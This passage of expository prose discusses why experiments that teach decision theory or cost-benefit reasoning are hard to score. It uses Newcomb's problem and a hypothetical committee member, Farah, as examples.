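Researchers could score this experiment because both strategies serve the same goal. If they taught causal and evidential decision theory, they could test whether people knew what each theory recommends and could spot new problems on which the theories disagree. They could also ask a month later whether people still stood by their choices. But they could not mark choices in Newcomb's problem as right or wrong without first deciding which theory is correct.

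The same difficulty arises in judging whether Farah uses cost-benefit reasoning only where it fits. Her colleagues on the budget committee might say she should use it more often, while her family might say she already uses it too much. To score her, an experimenter would have to decide whose view to adopt or ask Farah herself, and the course might have changed her answer.
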